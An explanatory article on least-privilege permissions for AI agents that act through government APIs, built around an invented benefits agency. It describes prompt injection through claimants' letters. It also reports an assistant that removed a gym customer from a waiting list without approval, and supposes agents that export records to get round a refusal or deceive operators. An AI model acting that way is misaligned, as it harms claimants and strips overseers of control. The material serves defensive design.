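# Safe permissions for AI agents acting through government and institutional APIs

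## How an AI agent acts on a government system

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. For example, a chatbot can explain how to report a change of address, while an agent can open the record and change the address. Since 2025, public bodies in several countries have used agents for tax cases, benefit applications and official certificates, with some agents serving staff and others serving the public. Whoever grants an agent access has to decide which records it may read, which it may change, on whose behalf it acts, and who steps in when it goes wrong.

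The example in this section is an invented benefits agency that pays 2 million claimants. Its AI agent reads their letters and handles 1,200 address changes in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 seconds. In 60 of those letters, the claimant also asks for payment into a new bank account. The agent reaches the agency's records through an API, an interface that lets one program read or change data held by another. This API accepts six kinds of request, called operations: find a person (up to 50 matches per call), read contact details, read payment history, change address, change bank account, and export a list.

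### One address change, from letter to record

A claimant writes to say that she has moved. The agency scans her letter. Its application, the ordinary software that surrounds the model, combines the text of the letter with the agency's standing instructions and a description of the six operations. The application sends the combined text to the model, which often runs on the computers of an outside company, the model supplier. This text is the model's context, meaning all the text it has to work from at that moment.

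The model returns only a request. Anthropic, which supplies the Claude models, describes the arrangement in *How tool use works* as a contract: the developer specifies the operations, the model determines when to call them, and "the model never runs anything on its own". The developer's code runs the operations, except for a few tools, such as web search, that Anthropic runs itself. For this letter, the model's first output is like a filled-in form that names the operation "find a person" and gives a surname, a date of birth and a claim number.

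Before the form reaches the records, the application can run it through a policy check, which is software outside the model that allows or blocks each request the agent makes. The application then attaches a token, a digital credential, usually short-lived, that shows what the sender may do. A token's scope is the set of operations and data it permits. The agency can also revoke a token, which means cancelling it before it expires. Because the application adds the token after the model has produced its request, the model doesn't need to see the token and so can't be tricked into revealing it by text in a letter.

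The record system checks the token and identifies the agent as a principal, an actor with its own permissions. It returns the matches and adds a line to the audit log, a protected record of who did what, on whose authority and with what result. The application adds the matches to the context below the letter and sends everything to the model again. In the loop Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's last response and the result of the call, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tool calls. The model identifies the claimant, requests her contact details, compares the old address with the one in her letter, and proposes "change address". The API changes the record and returns a confirmation. At three calls per letter, the day's letters require 3,600 calls.

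The letter stays in the model's context throughout, so its wording can influence the third call as easily as the first. The record system never receives the letter, so it cannot distinguish a change the claimant asked for from one the model misread, because both arrive with a valid token.

This splits knowledge and control among several parties. The claimant knows what she asked for but sees none of the calls. The caseworker responsible for her case may see only a note afterwards, unless the agency requires escalation, in which the agent stops and passes a request to a named person to decide. The agency sets the scope and bears the legal duty. The model supplier can alter the agent's behaviour by changing its model, and the record system can enforce only the limits set in the token and its own rules.

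### Whose agent is it?

In the example, the agency runs its own agent inside its own systems. The agency picks the model, writes the instructions, issues the token and can switch the agent off.

When a citizen's agent asks for a service, the agency controls none of the agent's software. If the claimant tells an assistant on her phone to report the move, the agency has to establish who she is and that she delegated the task, meaning that she gave the assistant this part of her authority within stated limits. An outside agent may also reach a public endpoint (an internet address where a system accepts requests) without any permission from the agency. The agency's only protection then is whatever restrictions the endpoint imposes on every caller.

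An agent that starts out helping a citizen can end up acting more like an intruder. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report that a customer's AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The user's errand was legitimate, but it did not entitle the assistant to remove someone else from the list.

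### Why permissions for people and programs fit agents badly

Offices know how to grant access to staff and to fixed programs. A caseworker's account may open almost any claimant's record, since nobody can predict which cases she will handle. The office accepts this because training, colleagues and the risk of dismissal restrain her, and she can open only so many files in a day. A script that posts the same batch of payments every night may have even wider access, but an engineer can read its code and know what it will do. *AI Insights* (2026), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, distinguishes this kind of traditional automation from AI agents, in which a language model does the planning. An agent with a caseworker's account can open the same records she can, but it works faster and has no fear of dismissal, and an engineer can't predict its next step by reading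 the code.

Suppose the search for the claimant returns nothing because she misspelt her own name. A script would stop with an error, but an agent may try the surname alone, work through 50 matches, open several strangers' contact details to compare them, and finally export a list and search that. The record system will allow all of this if the token permits it. Agents pursue outcomes even when people have defined the objective loosely, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) points out, and they adapt to the results they get. Much of their value comes from this persistence, but it also makes it more important to follow the old rule of least privilege, under which an actor gets only the access its present task needs. A caseworker who doesn't need the export function will probably leave it unused for years, but an agent may try it when other searches fail.

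An agent's speed also increases the harm from a repeated error. If the model tends to leave out flat numbers, the agency's agent can corrupt up to 150 records an hour, and post goes to the wrong door until somebody notices.

The material an agent reads can also mislead it. Anyone can write to a benefits agency, and a letter could include a line below the signature telling the reader to move claim 4471 to a different bank account. If the agent obeys, it has fallen for a prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or tool result that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a job candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application.

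The comparison in that title explains why the weakness is so hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate as data so that the database never executes it. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it receives the agency's instructions and the claimant's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what text should follow. Developers can mark the letter as data and train the model to give it less weight, which makes a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix the weakness completely.

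On that view, the model is best understood as a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Whoever wrote the hostile letter has no right to touch claim 4471, but the agent may have that right for every claim in the system, and the API checks only the agent's token. David C therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much damage through a model that can call APIs as with direct access to them. For the invented agency, with all six operations in scope, that damage ranges from one diverted payment to a copied list of claimants. This assessment depends on the scope of the agent's token, not on how well the agent usually behaves.

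Agents can also start other agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists typical roles, including a planner that breaks a goal into steps, an executor that calls the APIs and a supervisor that pauses work for approval. Dividing the work can improve safety because the agent that reads letters does not need permission to change records. But if the first of five agents passes its whole token to the others, the record system treats all five as one principal, and the audit log cannot show which of them changed the address.

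Government security advisers now treat these as a distinct kind of problem. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, highlighted privilege escalation (an actor gaining more access than intended), emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability. According to TechInformed's report on the guidance, an agent with too many privileges can increase the damage from a single compromise.

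### What differs in the public sector

Nearly all of this would also apply to a bank, but a bank's customer can move her money elsewhere, while only one agency pays this claimant's benefit. To receive it, she must give her address and bank details, and perhaps her income and family circumstances, so her doing so is poor evidence that she accepts what an agent does with them. Her main recourse is to complain. Yet only 8 of 36 member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI, according to the survey behind the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

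A public body's powers also come from statute, and the law may reserve a decision for a particular official. If an agent suspends a payment without that official, the decision could have no legal force, even if the facts justified it. Technical permission to perform an operation is therefore different from legal authority to do so, and an operation's name does not always show whether it needs that authority. Even an operation that sounds clerical, such as "change address", can change what a claimant receives where support for rent depends on the area. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants expert human insight in any critical decision such systems make, so the agency has to work out which of its 1,200 daily changes are critical.

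A mistake can also stop someone's income. Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide fraud cases with no human review from 2013 to 2015. TECLA, a technology vendor, reports on its blog that the system flagged more than 40,000 people, that a later review found roughly 85 to 93% of the findings wrong, and that the state settled a lawsuit for $20 million in 2022. A vendor's blog is a weak source for the exact figures. Still, the case shows that a bad decision rule can affect many people when software has authority over claimants and nobody checks each case. It doesn't show how often agents err, because MiDAS was an older kind of algorithm that couldn't improvise as an agent can.

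### Agents in public bodies today

Public bodies have been cautious about letting agents alter records, and some prominent services still mainly answer questions. America.gov, which the US government launched in late September 2026 with Google as technology partner, draws on more than 29,000 official sources but cannot yet file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). The UK announced a pilot assistant for GOV.UK on 27 January 2026 (AI News, 2026). Its supplier, Anthropic, describes it as an agentic system that will guide people through government processes, starting with employment.

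Inside government agencies, AI agents mostly prepare work for staff. In November 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service began rolling out Salesforce's Agentforce in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices for tasks such as searching and summarising cases. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025) cites a Salesforce executive as saying that the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or disburse funds. The following month, Riverside County in California showed a prototype closer to the invented agency. A caseworker gives the agent a client's name and the web address of a benefit application. The agent searches the county's case management system and other databases, fills in the fields it can and flags the gaps. The caseworker reviews the form before submitting it, as Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes.

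The United Arab Emirates has the largest stated ambition. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister said that half of government sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). The first four agents followed in May, for procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them largely as aids to existing teams, a more limited role than the target envisages.

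Ukraine has gone further in delivering a finished service. In September 2025, Diia, the state's online portal for documents and services, gained an assistant that issues income certificates on request. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used it and it had issued over 6,000 certificates, or about three for every hundred users. The mobile version launched on 14 May 2026 with residency certificates for adults and children. It also notifies people of traffic fines and gives them a link to pay, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. The assistant runs on Google's Gemini, and the ministry says that personal data stays within Diia's secured perimeter. The ministry also says that 3 million citizens used the mobile agent in its first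 month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). Issuing a certificate, unlike changing an address, leaves the underlying record intact, so a wrong certificate can do harm but can be corrected from that record.

The invented agency's task has a real counterpart in a GOV.UK test environment. In *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users*, Kowalczyk describes an agent with a map of government services. When a person moves house, the agent could get their address updated across departments, then offer council tax and the electoral register as further tasks. Some of the services in the experiment do not yet exist across government.

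## Deciding which tasks to give an agent

The invented agency receives 1,200 change-of-address letters a day partly because it asks claimants to write them. If another department already holds the new address and may lawfully share it, the agency could stop asking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest considering whether to cut back or abolish a low-value process, because this may carry less risk than giving it to an agent.

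### Does the task need an agent?

If the agency does need to ask, a better form may be enough. An online form with separate boxes for flat number, street and postcode gives an ordinary program everything it needs to update the record. If three quarters of claimants used it, 300 letters a day would remain, many of them probably from people who find online forms hardest.

Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), an optional guide for public bodies in the Australian state of New South Wales, has a ten-item checklist for deciding whether such work suits an agent. The address letters clearly meet three of the items: they arrive as free text, there are many of them, and the agency can measure the result. They don't involve live data feeds or a team of specialists, and an unexpected result at one step rarely changes the next. For a task that meets few of the items, Digital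 NSW recommends simpler automation or a chatbot. None of the ten items covers what happens when the agent gets something wrong, so the checklist can't show that using an agent is safe.

Another design falls between a form and an agent. A model with no access to the API reads each letter and fills in the claimant's name, claim number and new address. A fixed program then finds and changes the record, taking the same steps every time. A hostile letter could still produce a false address, but it couldn't start an export, because the model doesn't choose the operations. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that fixed workflows of this kind may serve some tasks better than agents.

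An agent is more useful when letters don't follow a pattern. One claimant reports a move, a new partner and a missing payment in one letter, and another gives her late husband's claim number. The invented agency keeps its agent because it receives many letters like these.

### Grading the six operations

The agency should grade each operation separately, because a token permits or withholds individual operations. Official methods tend to grade a whole system at once. Canadian federal departments must use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which places an automated decision system on one of four levels using 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about the impact on people and their surroundings account for 52 of those points. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would get 31%, which the tool classes as "moderate impact".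 A real project would score points in other areas too, but adding up scores can hide one severe danger among many mild answers.

Australia's method avoids that problem. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment*, officials rate each category of risk by likelihood and consequence, and the highest rating becomes the overall one. If they are uncertain or disagree, they choose the higher rating. Using the highest rating suits permissions better because an attacker needs only one dangerous operation.

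The agency can apply the same rule to four questions about each operation:

- How sensitive is the data? Identity and contact details count as medium, while information about money, health or family counts as high.
- Can the agency undo the harm? The answer is medium if some harm comes before the correction and high if the loss is likely to be permanent. Reading changes nothing in the record, so the first question covers the risk of disclosure.
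- How many people can one call affect? One person is low, up to 50 is medium, and more than 50 is high.
- Does the operation have legal effect? The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* offers a broad test: whether a decision could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Here, a direct effect on a payment counts as high.

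IMDA also lists factors that make a failure more likely, including the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. In the example, one agent performs all six operations after reading letters from strangers, so these factors hardly differ between the operations, and the grades below depend only on harm.

| Operation | Data | Undoing the harm | People per call | Legal effect | Grade and main reason |
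|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a person | Medium | Low | Medium (up to 50) | Low | Medium: one search can show the agent 49 strangers |
| Read contact details | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium: a home address can endanger someone in hiding |
| Read payment history | High | Low | Low | Low | High: payments reveal income and sometimes disability |
| Change address | Medium | Medium | Low | Low, or high where rent support depends on the area | Medium, or high for claimants with that support |
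| Change bank account | High | High | Low | High | High: the agency may never recover a diverted payment |
| Export a list | High | Low | High (up to 2 million) | Low | High: one call can copy the whole caseload |

The grade for "change address" depends on the claimant, so the agency needs a rule that separates people whose rent support could change from everyone else. Calls can also look safer individually than as a series. If searches never overlapped, 40,000 searches returning 50 matches each would cover all 2 million claimants. At its normal rate of 3,600 calls a day, the agent could run them in about 11 days without any exports.

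Officials can easily misjudge whether they can undo a change. Restoring an old account number takes seconds, but money may already have gone to the new one. IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, which sells automation software, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover what the impostor copied. The case study reports annual licence savings of $121,000 but gives no error rate, so it is better evidence for the method than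 for the safety of the result.

### The cyber agencies' advice: low-risk tasks only

None of the six operations has a low grade, which puts the invented agency at odds with the cyber agencies' joint guidance of May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices, testing methods and standards mature, they want organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

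They divide the dangers into five classes:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when an attacker steals or imitates its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the system up. For example, software might check the agent's permission once at start-up and rely on that answer all day.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that misread an instruction, deceive their operators, obey an attacker or find a harmful shortcut. An agent told to keep a server running might block security updates because they require a restart.
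- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, which can spread one error through the whole system.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a result and nobody can work out which of them, or which design choice, caused it.

The guidance illustrates privilege risks with an invented procurement office that lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the office gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job.

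At the benefits agency, the minor tool could be the program that scans letters. The procurement case and the guidance's other scenarios show how failures could unfold, but the agency can't use them to estimate how often to expect one.

The guidance also includes safeguards for high-impact actions, such as human approval and credentials issued only when needed. These are better read as protection in case an agent crosses the low-risk limit than as a sign that the limit is negotiable, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work on its own. On that reading, the benefits agency's agent should not have access to claimants' records at all.

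### What Australian agencies must do, and what they should do

A month later, on 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published a more permissive document, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which does not restrict agents to low-risk tasks. Its eight new statements are divided into 25 criteria, of which 14 are mandatory for agencies and 11 are recommended. It also extends an existing duty to shut systems down securely.

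| Stage | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Make a person accountable, maintain human oversight, explain decisions | Set up a layer that coordinates the agents |
| Memory | No new requirement | Control what agents store and for how long |
| Design | Define the need, order the tasks, restrict access, build in fail-safes | List each agent's tools, map decision points, plan for growth |
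| Data | Secure the exchange of data between agents | Route each task to a suitable agent |
| Choice of model | Match the agent and model to the task | Weigh cost against capability, choose suitable prompting methods |
| Testing | Test the agent against unexpected inputs and check how it works with tools, its environment and memory | No new recommendation |
| Tools | No new requirement | Choose suitable tools and protocols, give only necessary access |
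| Monitoring | Monitor agents continuously | Run a central control tower for oversight |
| Shutdown | Remove agents along with their data and tools | No new recommendation |

The split between mandatory and recommended measures is sometimes odd. Restricting an agent's access is mandatory at the design stage, yet Digital Transformation Agency guidance on choosing tools only recommends "only necessary tool access". Similarly, human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions comes under a mandatory criterion, while keeping approvals for high-impact tools is only recommended. An official who connects an agent to a "change bank account" tool must therefore provide for human oversight, but the addendum only recommends formal approval for the tool.

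The addendum also describes itself as "best practice guidance" that agencies are expected to apply, so it is less clear how binding its "must" is. A separate government policy sets firmer duties. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, agencies must finish an impact assessment before they deploy any AI use within the policy's scope. A high inherent risk rating doesn't prohibit a project, but agencies must report it internally and place it under a board or senior executive. Once they decide to deploy, they must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least every 12 months.

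The addendum sets one firm condition, which is that agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that data quality, governance and security are fit for the agent's level of autonomy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. The cyber agencies' limit depends on the task rather than the agency's preparation, so a well-prepared benefits agency could meet the Australian condition and still break that limit.

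An Australian benefits agency would have to reconcile the two positions, since the Australian Signals Directorate is part of the same government. The positions are similar for bank accounts. The Digital Transformation Agency gives payments and entitlements as examples of sensitive actions that a person might approve in advance, and the cyber agencies want human approval before any high-impact action. They differ mainly on medium-grade operations, such as an ordinary change of address.

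### What caution costs

One argument for the cyber agencies' limit is that testing can establish little about whether an agent is secure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". There is also no complete defence against prompt injection, and claimants can't switch to a more careful benefits provider. Michigan's fraud system showed that an automated error can harm many people before anyone corrects it. Waiting is also easier to reverse than a leak of claimants' data, since an agency that waits can still adopt an agent next year.

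Limiting agents to non-sensitive tasks would exclude almost everything a benefits agency does, because even a simple enquiry about a claim involves personal data. Delay also harms people. While a letter reporting a change of address waits to be processed, appointment notices go to the old home, and a claimant who misses an appointment may lose money. Someone who gives up on a difficult form may never receive a benefit they are entitled to. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) expects agents to speed up responses and reduce administrative work, particularly in high-volume, rules-based workflows, but its launch statement gives no figures. Digital NSW would use traditional automation for rules-based work, so some of the expected gain may not require an agent.

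People will use agents to deal with public services even if an agency doesn't offer its own. *We need “semantic” alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) reports that people already paste government links into ChatGPT and ask it to explain procedures or even carry them out. If claimants rely on outside assistants because the official service is slow, the agency has less control over the software acting for them. That is a reason to improve the service, though a good form might do this as well as an agent.

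As a rough calculation, suppose caseworkers spend ten minutes on each letter, so each day's 1,200 letters take 200 hours, or a full day's work for 25 caseworkers. Suppose also that letters wait five days, and that caseworkers record 1% of addresses wrongly and the agent 2%. If the agent removes the wait, then for each day's letters, claimants spend a total of 6,000 fewer days with an outdated address, but the agent makes 12 extra mistakes. Measured only by the number of days an address is wrong, the agent does better unless those extra mistakes last more than 500 days on average.

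For an ordinary change of address, this favours the Australian position, provided that the agency finds mistakes quickly and no simpler system could remove the wait. The same reasoning doesn't work for bank accounts, because an attacker chooses which letters to send and will send more after one succeeds, which a past error rate can't predict. Keeping the 60 bank requests with caseworkers would take only ten hours of work a day under the same assumption, and protecting claimants' income justifies that time.

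Every figure in the calculation is an assumption, and neither the joint guidance nor the Australian addendum supplies real ones. The agency can measure the waiting time and error rate of its current process, as Digital NSW recommends doing before a pilot. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for American state and local agencies, lists a clear purpose and a measure of success as its first principle. Without a baseline, the agency could blame the agent for mistakes its caseworkers already make, or credit it with savings that a better form would have produced.

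For the invented agency, the most defensible choice is to let the agent propose ordinary address changes, and make them itself only after testing in stages. Caseworkers should handle bank accounts and any move that could alter rent support. The agent shouldn't have access to payment histories or exports, because the task doesn't require them.

### Four threats to plan for

The agency's safeguards have to deal with four kinds of trouble:

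- A hostile outsider wants money or personal data. He might forge a claimant's letter asking for a new bank account, which could fool a caseworker too, or hide an instruction to the agent in an ordinary letter.
- A dishonest insider uses the agent to get around her own limits. She might ask it to find a former partner's address in a record she can't open herself, leaving the agent's name in the audit log.
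- An honest mistake needs no attacker. A claimant writes an unclear house number, the model confuses two people with the same name, or a manager gives the agent an ambiguous instruction.
- An agent pursues its goal past a refusal. The record system blocks "read contact details" because the claimant is hiding from a violent relative, so the agent exports a list and finds her address there.

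## Limiting each permission to the task

An agent can find a hidden claimant in an exported list only if its token permits exports. Least privilege prevents this in advance by withholding permissions the work doesn't require, but its effect depends on how large a unit of work the agency applies it to. For staff, that unit is usually the whole job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much smaller unit for agents, the single tool call. A valid token shows that somebody once gave the agent access, but not that a particular call on a particular record belongs to the current task.

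### Five levels of least privilege

The simplest limit is to leave operations the task doesn't need, such as "export a list", "read payment history" or "change bank account", out of the tool descriptions that the agency's application gives the model. The model is then unlikely to request them, but the token must exclude them too, because the API checks only the token. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) reports that companies typically give an agent every tool its role might need and keep them all available during every task.

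Even a tool that the task needs is unnecessary for most of the task. An address change takes three steps: find the claimant, read her contact details, change the address. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the excess by counting, at each step, the operations that the agent could use but doesn't need, and adding up the counts. For the invented agency the sum looks like this:

| How the agent gets access | Unneeded operations at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
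|---|---|---|
| All six operations throughout | 5, 5, 5 | 15 |
| The three it needs, throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Each operation when first needed, then kept | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Each operation for its own step only | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Across 12 simulated workflows, the same four arrangements averaged 117, 26, 13 and 0. The last average is 0 because Yu and colleagues told the software exactly which operation each step required. An agency would have to work that out itself, and would sometimes get it wrong.

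A permission can also limit the arguments, which are the values an agent fills into a request, such as a claim number or a new address. Most web services share access through OAuth, a standard in which a user approves a set of scopes and the service issues a token for them. A scope normally names an operation without limiting its arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. Her bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and once she agrees, the agent may send any amount to anyone. Ready-made software for building agents often leaves arguments unrestricted too. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorise each call. With that default, an official who gives an agent only the address tool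 has still allowed it to change 2 million addresses.

Permissions also need to limit how much data each call returns. "Find a person" returns up to 50 matches, so 1,200 searches a day could show the agent as many as 58,800 strangers. If the search required a claim number and a date of birth, and returned a record only when both matched, the agent would see almost no strangers. Limits on single calls don't control what an agent can learn by combining results from many calls, which Surapani and colleagues count among the main unsolved problems in the field. One partial remedy is a permission that depends on how it has already been used. Meng (2024) describes policies such as "read each email at most once", which increased response time by 4.3%. Another is to cap volume, which a later section covers.

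Finally, an agent that starts a sub-agent should pass on only the permissions the subtask needs. The usual formal rule is that a sub-agent may make only requests that its parent is permitted to make. This stops authority from growing as agents delegate work, but it still lets a parent copy its whole permission to each of five sub-agents. The agency also has to require parents to narrow the permissions they pass on. For example, a sub-agent that only reads letters should get no access to the API.

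### One address change, before and after

Suppose the agency's first token lets its agent "read and write claimant records". Those five words cover all six operations. The token may look respectable in other ways. In the experiments of *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the broad token had a valid signature, an expiry date and a named task, but nothing in it restricted the action or the record. Written out as a policy, the agency's version is short:

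```
BEFORE
holder:       letters agent
may:          read and write claimant records
claimants:    all 2 million
expires:      never
```

The narrow version has more lines because each one takes something away:

```
AFTER
holder:       letters agent
case:         8841, change of address, open
claimant:     the one person matched to case 8841
may read:     current address
may change:   address, once
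sub-agents:   none
expires:      when the case closes, or after 15 minutes
```

Under this policy, the agent can't search for the claimant, so an ordinary program has to identify her first. The model reads the letter and extracts a claim number, a date of birth and the new address. The program then looks for a record that matches both the claim number and the date of birth. If it finds exactly one, it opens the case and issues the permission. If it finds none, or if the record carries a safety warning or rent support that depends on the area, the letter goes to a caseworker. Until the agent has passed its tests, the agency can replace "may change" with "may propose".

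| What goes wrong | Damage under the broad permission | Damage under the narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| A letter hides an instruction to redirect claim 4471's payments | The agent can change that bank account, or any other | None: the API refuses |
| Someone steals the token | The thief can copy or alter every record until the agency notices | The thief can see or change one address for up to 15 minutes |
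| A caseworker asks the agent for her former partner's address | The agent can read it to her | The agent can read it only while he has an address case open |
| The agent looks for a way round a refusal | It can export all 2 million records | It has no other operation to try |
| Someone forges a letter with a claimant's correct details | The forger can redirect her post and her payments | The forger can redirect her post |
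| The model keeps leaving out flat numbers | 150 wrong addresses an hour | 150 wrong addresses an hour |

The last row doesn't improve because every one of those changes concerns the right person, the right field and an open case. Least privilege limits what a call can reach, but the API can't verify that the claimant lives in flat 4. The forged letter gets through for a similar reason. Its details match, so the program issues a narrow permission that benefits the wrong person. Preventing that requires evidence of who sent the letter, which is a matter of identity.

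The 15-minute limit alone would still leave about 38 permissions valid at any moment, because a letter arrives every 24 seconds. Cancelling each permission when its case closes leaves only the permissions for cases the agent is working on.

### How real APIs divide access

Health records have some of the most fine-grained scopes in public use. *SMART App Launch*, a specification from the health-data standards body HL7, builds each scope from three parts. In "patient/Observation.rs", the first part limits access to one patient, the second names a type of record, and the letters permit reading and searching. Other letters stand for creating, updating and deleting. An app can add a filter so that it sees only observations that are laboratory results. In the United States, HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires servers to support scopes for each type of record and some filtered scopes.

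A benefits agency could express most of the narrow policy above with scopes like these, but the scopes would still be too coarse in several places. HL7 points out that a scope for adding blood pressure readings also lets an app add every other kind of observation. A wildcard scope covers all the data a server offers now and any it adds later. In HL7's example, a patient approves access when the server offers only basic personal details, but her approval would also cover genetic data if the server began to offer it. The server may also grant something different from what the app requested, so an app that asked only for allergies could receive the whole record.

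The bigger difficulty for an agency's own agent is that the one-patient limit comes with the "patient" scopes. HL7 provides "system" scopes for software that runs with no user present, such as a letters agent working through the post overnight. One of its examples for these scopes is a bulk export of everything on the server. The server's own policy for the agent can still narrow its access, but HL7 leaves whoever runs the server to write that policy.

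Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, offers a simpler arrangement. Its Blue Button API holds claims data for more than 64 million people, according to the *API Documentation* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. A member can let an app see four years of her claims for hospital care, medical services and prescriptions. CMS says the scopes exist mainly to give members finer control over what they share. A member can, for instance, withhold her basic profile information from an app. This arrangement suits an app that keeps a person's medical history, but an agent that has to explain one prescription charge needs only one claim. Four years of claims would reveal a good deal about her health to the agent and to anyone who hijacked it.

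In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the published permission tables for Google's APIs and for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace products. For 30 to 33% of the Graph tasks and 3% of Google's, no single smallest permission exists, because two or more permissions would each be enough on their own and each allows something the others don't. For example, an agent can read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database with either a permission that allows 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that allows 565. The read-only permission better protects against damage, but someone more worried about leaks might well choose the one that allows fewer operations.

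Official risk ratings may not distinguish between permissions that are sufficient for a task. For one Graph task, either of two permissions is enough. One reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11, but Microsoft puts both at its highest privilege level. Xu generated the tasks from the tables themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often a working agent would face such a choice. But they show that "pick the smallest scope" is sometimes an incomplete instruction, and that an agency should write down whether it is more concerned about disclosure or alteration.

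### Fixed in advance, or derived for each task

Officials wrote the narrow policy in advance as a template, with blanks for the case and the claimant. They can read it, test it and defend it to an auditor. This works because every address change needs the same access. An agent that takes open-ended requests is harder to limit, since a fixed permission has to cover every task it might receive. Several research systems instead generate a separate permission for each request.

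*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. A solver then counts the operations each scope opens and finds the set of scopes that covers the plan with the lowest total count. If one scope opens ten operations and covers both calls in a plan, while two others open three and four and cover one call each, the solver picks the pair because their total is seven. The user approves any scope the agent doesn't yet have, and a checker outside the model blocks calls outside the approved set.

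Zhu and colleagues tested this approach on artificial requests to ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. The approach added 1 to 6% to the time a request took, excluding the time people spent answering. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the smallest set in 70 to 83% of cases and open models in 20 to 34%. They also ran the solver on products already in use and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had requested scopes covering 50 operations, including deleting emails, when its advertised functions needed only 32 operations, which did not include deletion.

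MiniScope's drawback is that it interrupts the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it required confirmation for 18 to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. It also doesn't restrict the arguments of a call, so at the benefits agency it would limit the agent to "change address" without limiting whose address the agent could change.

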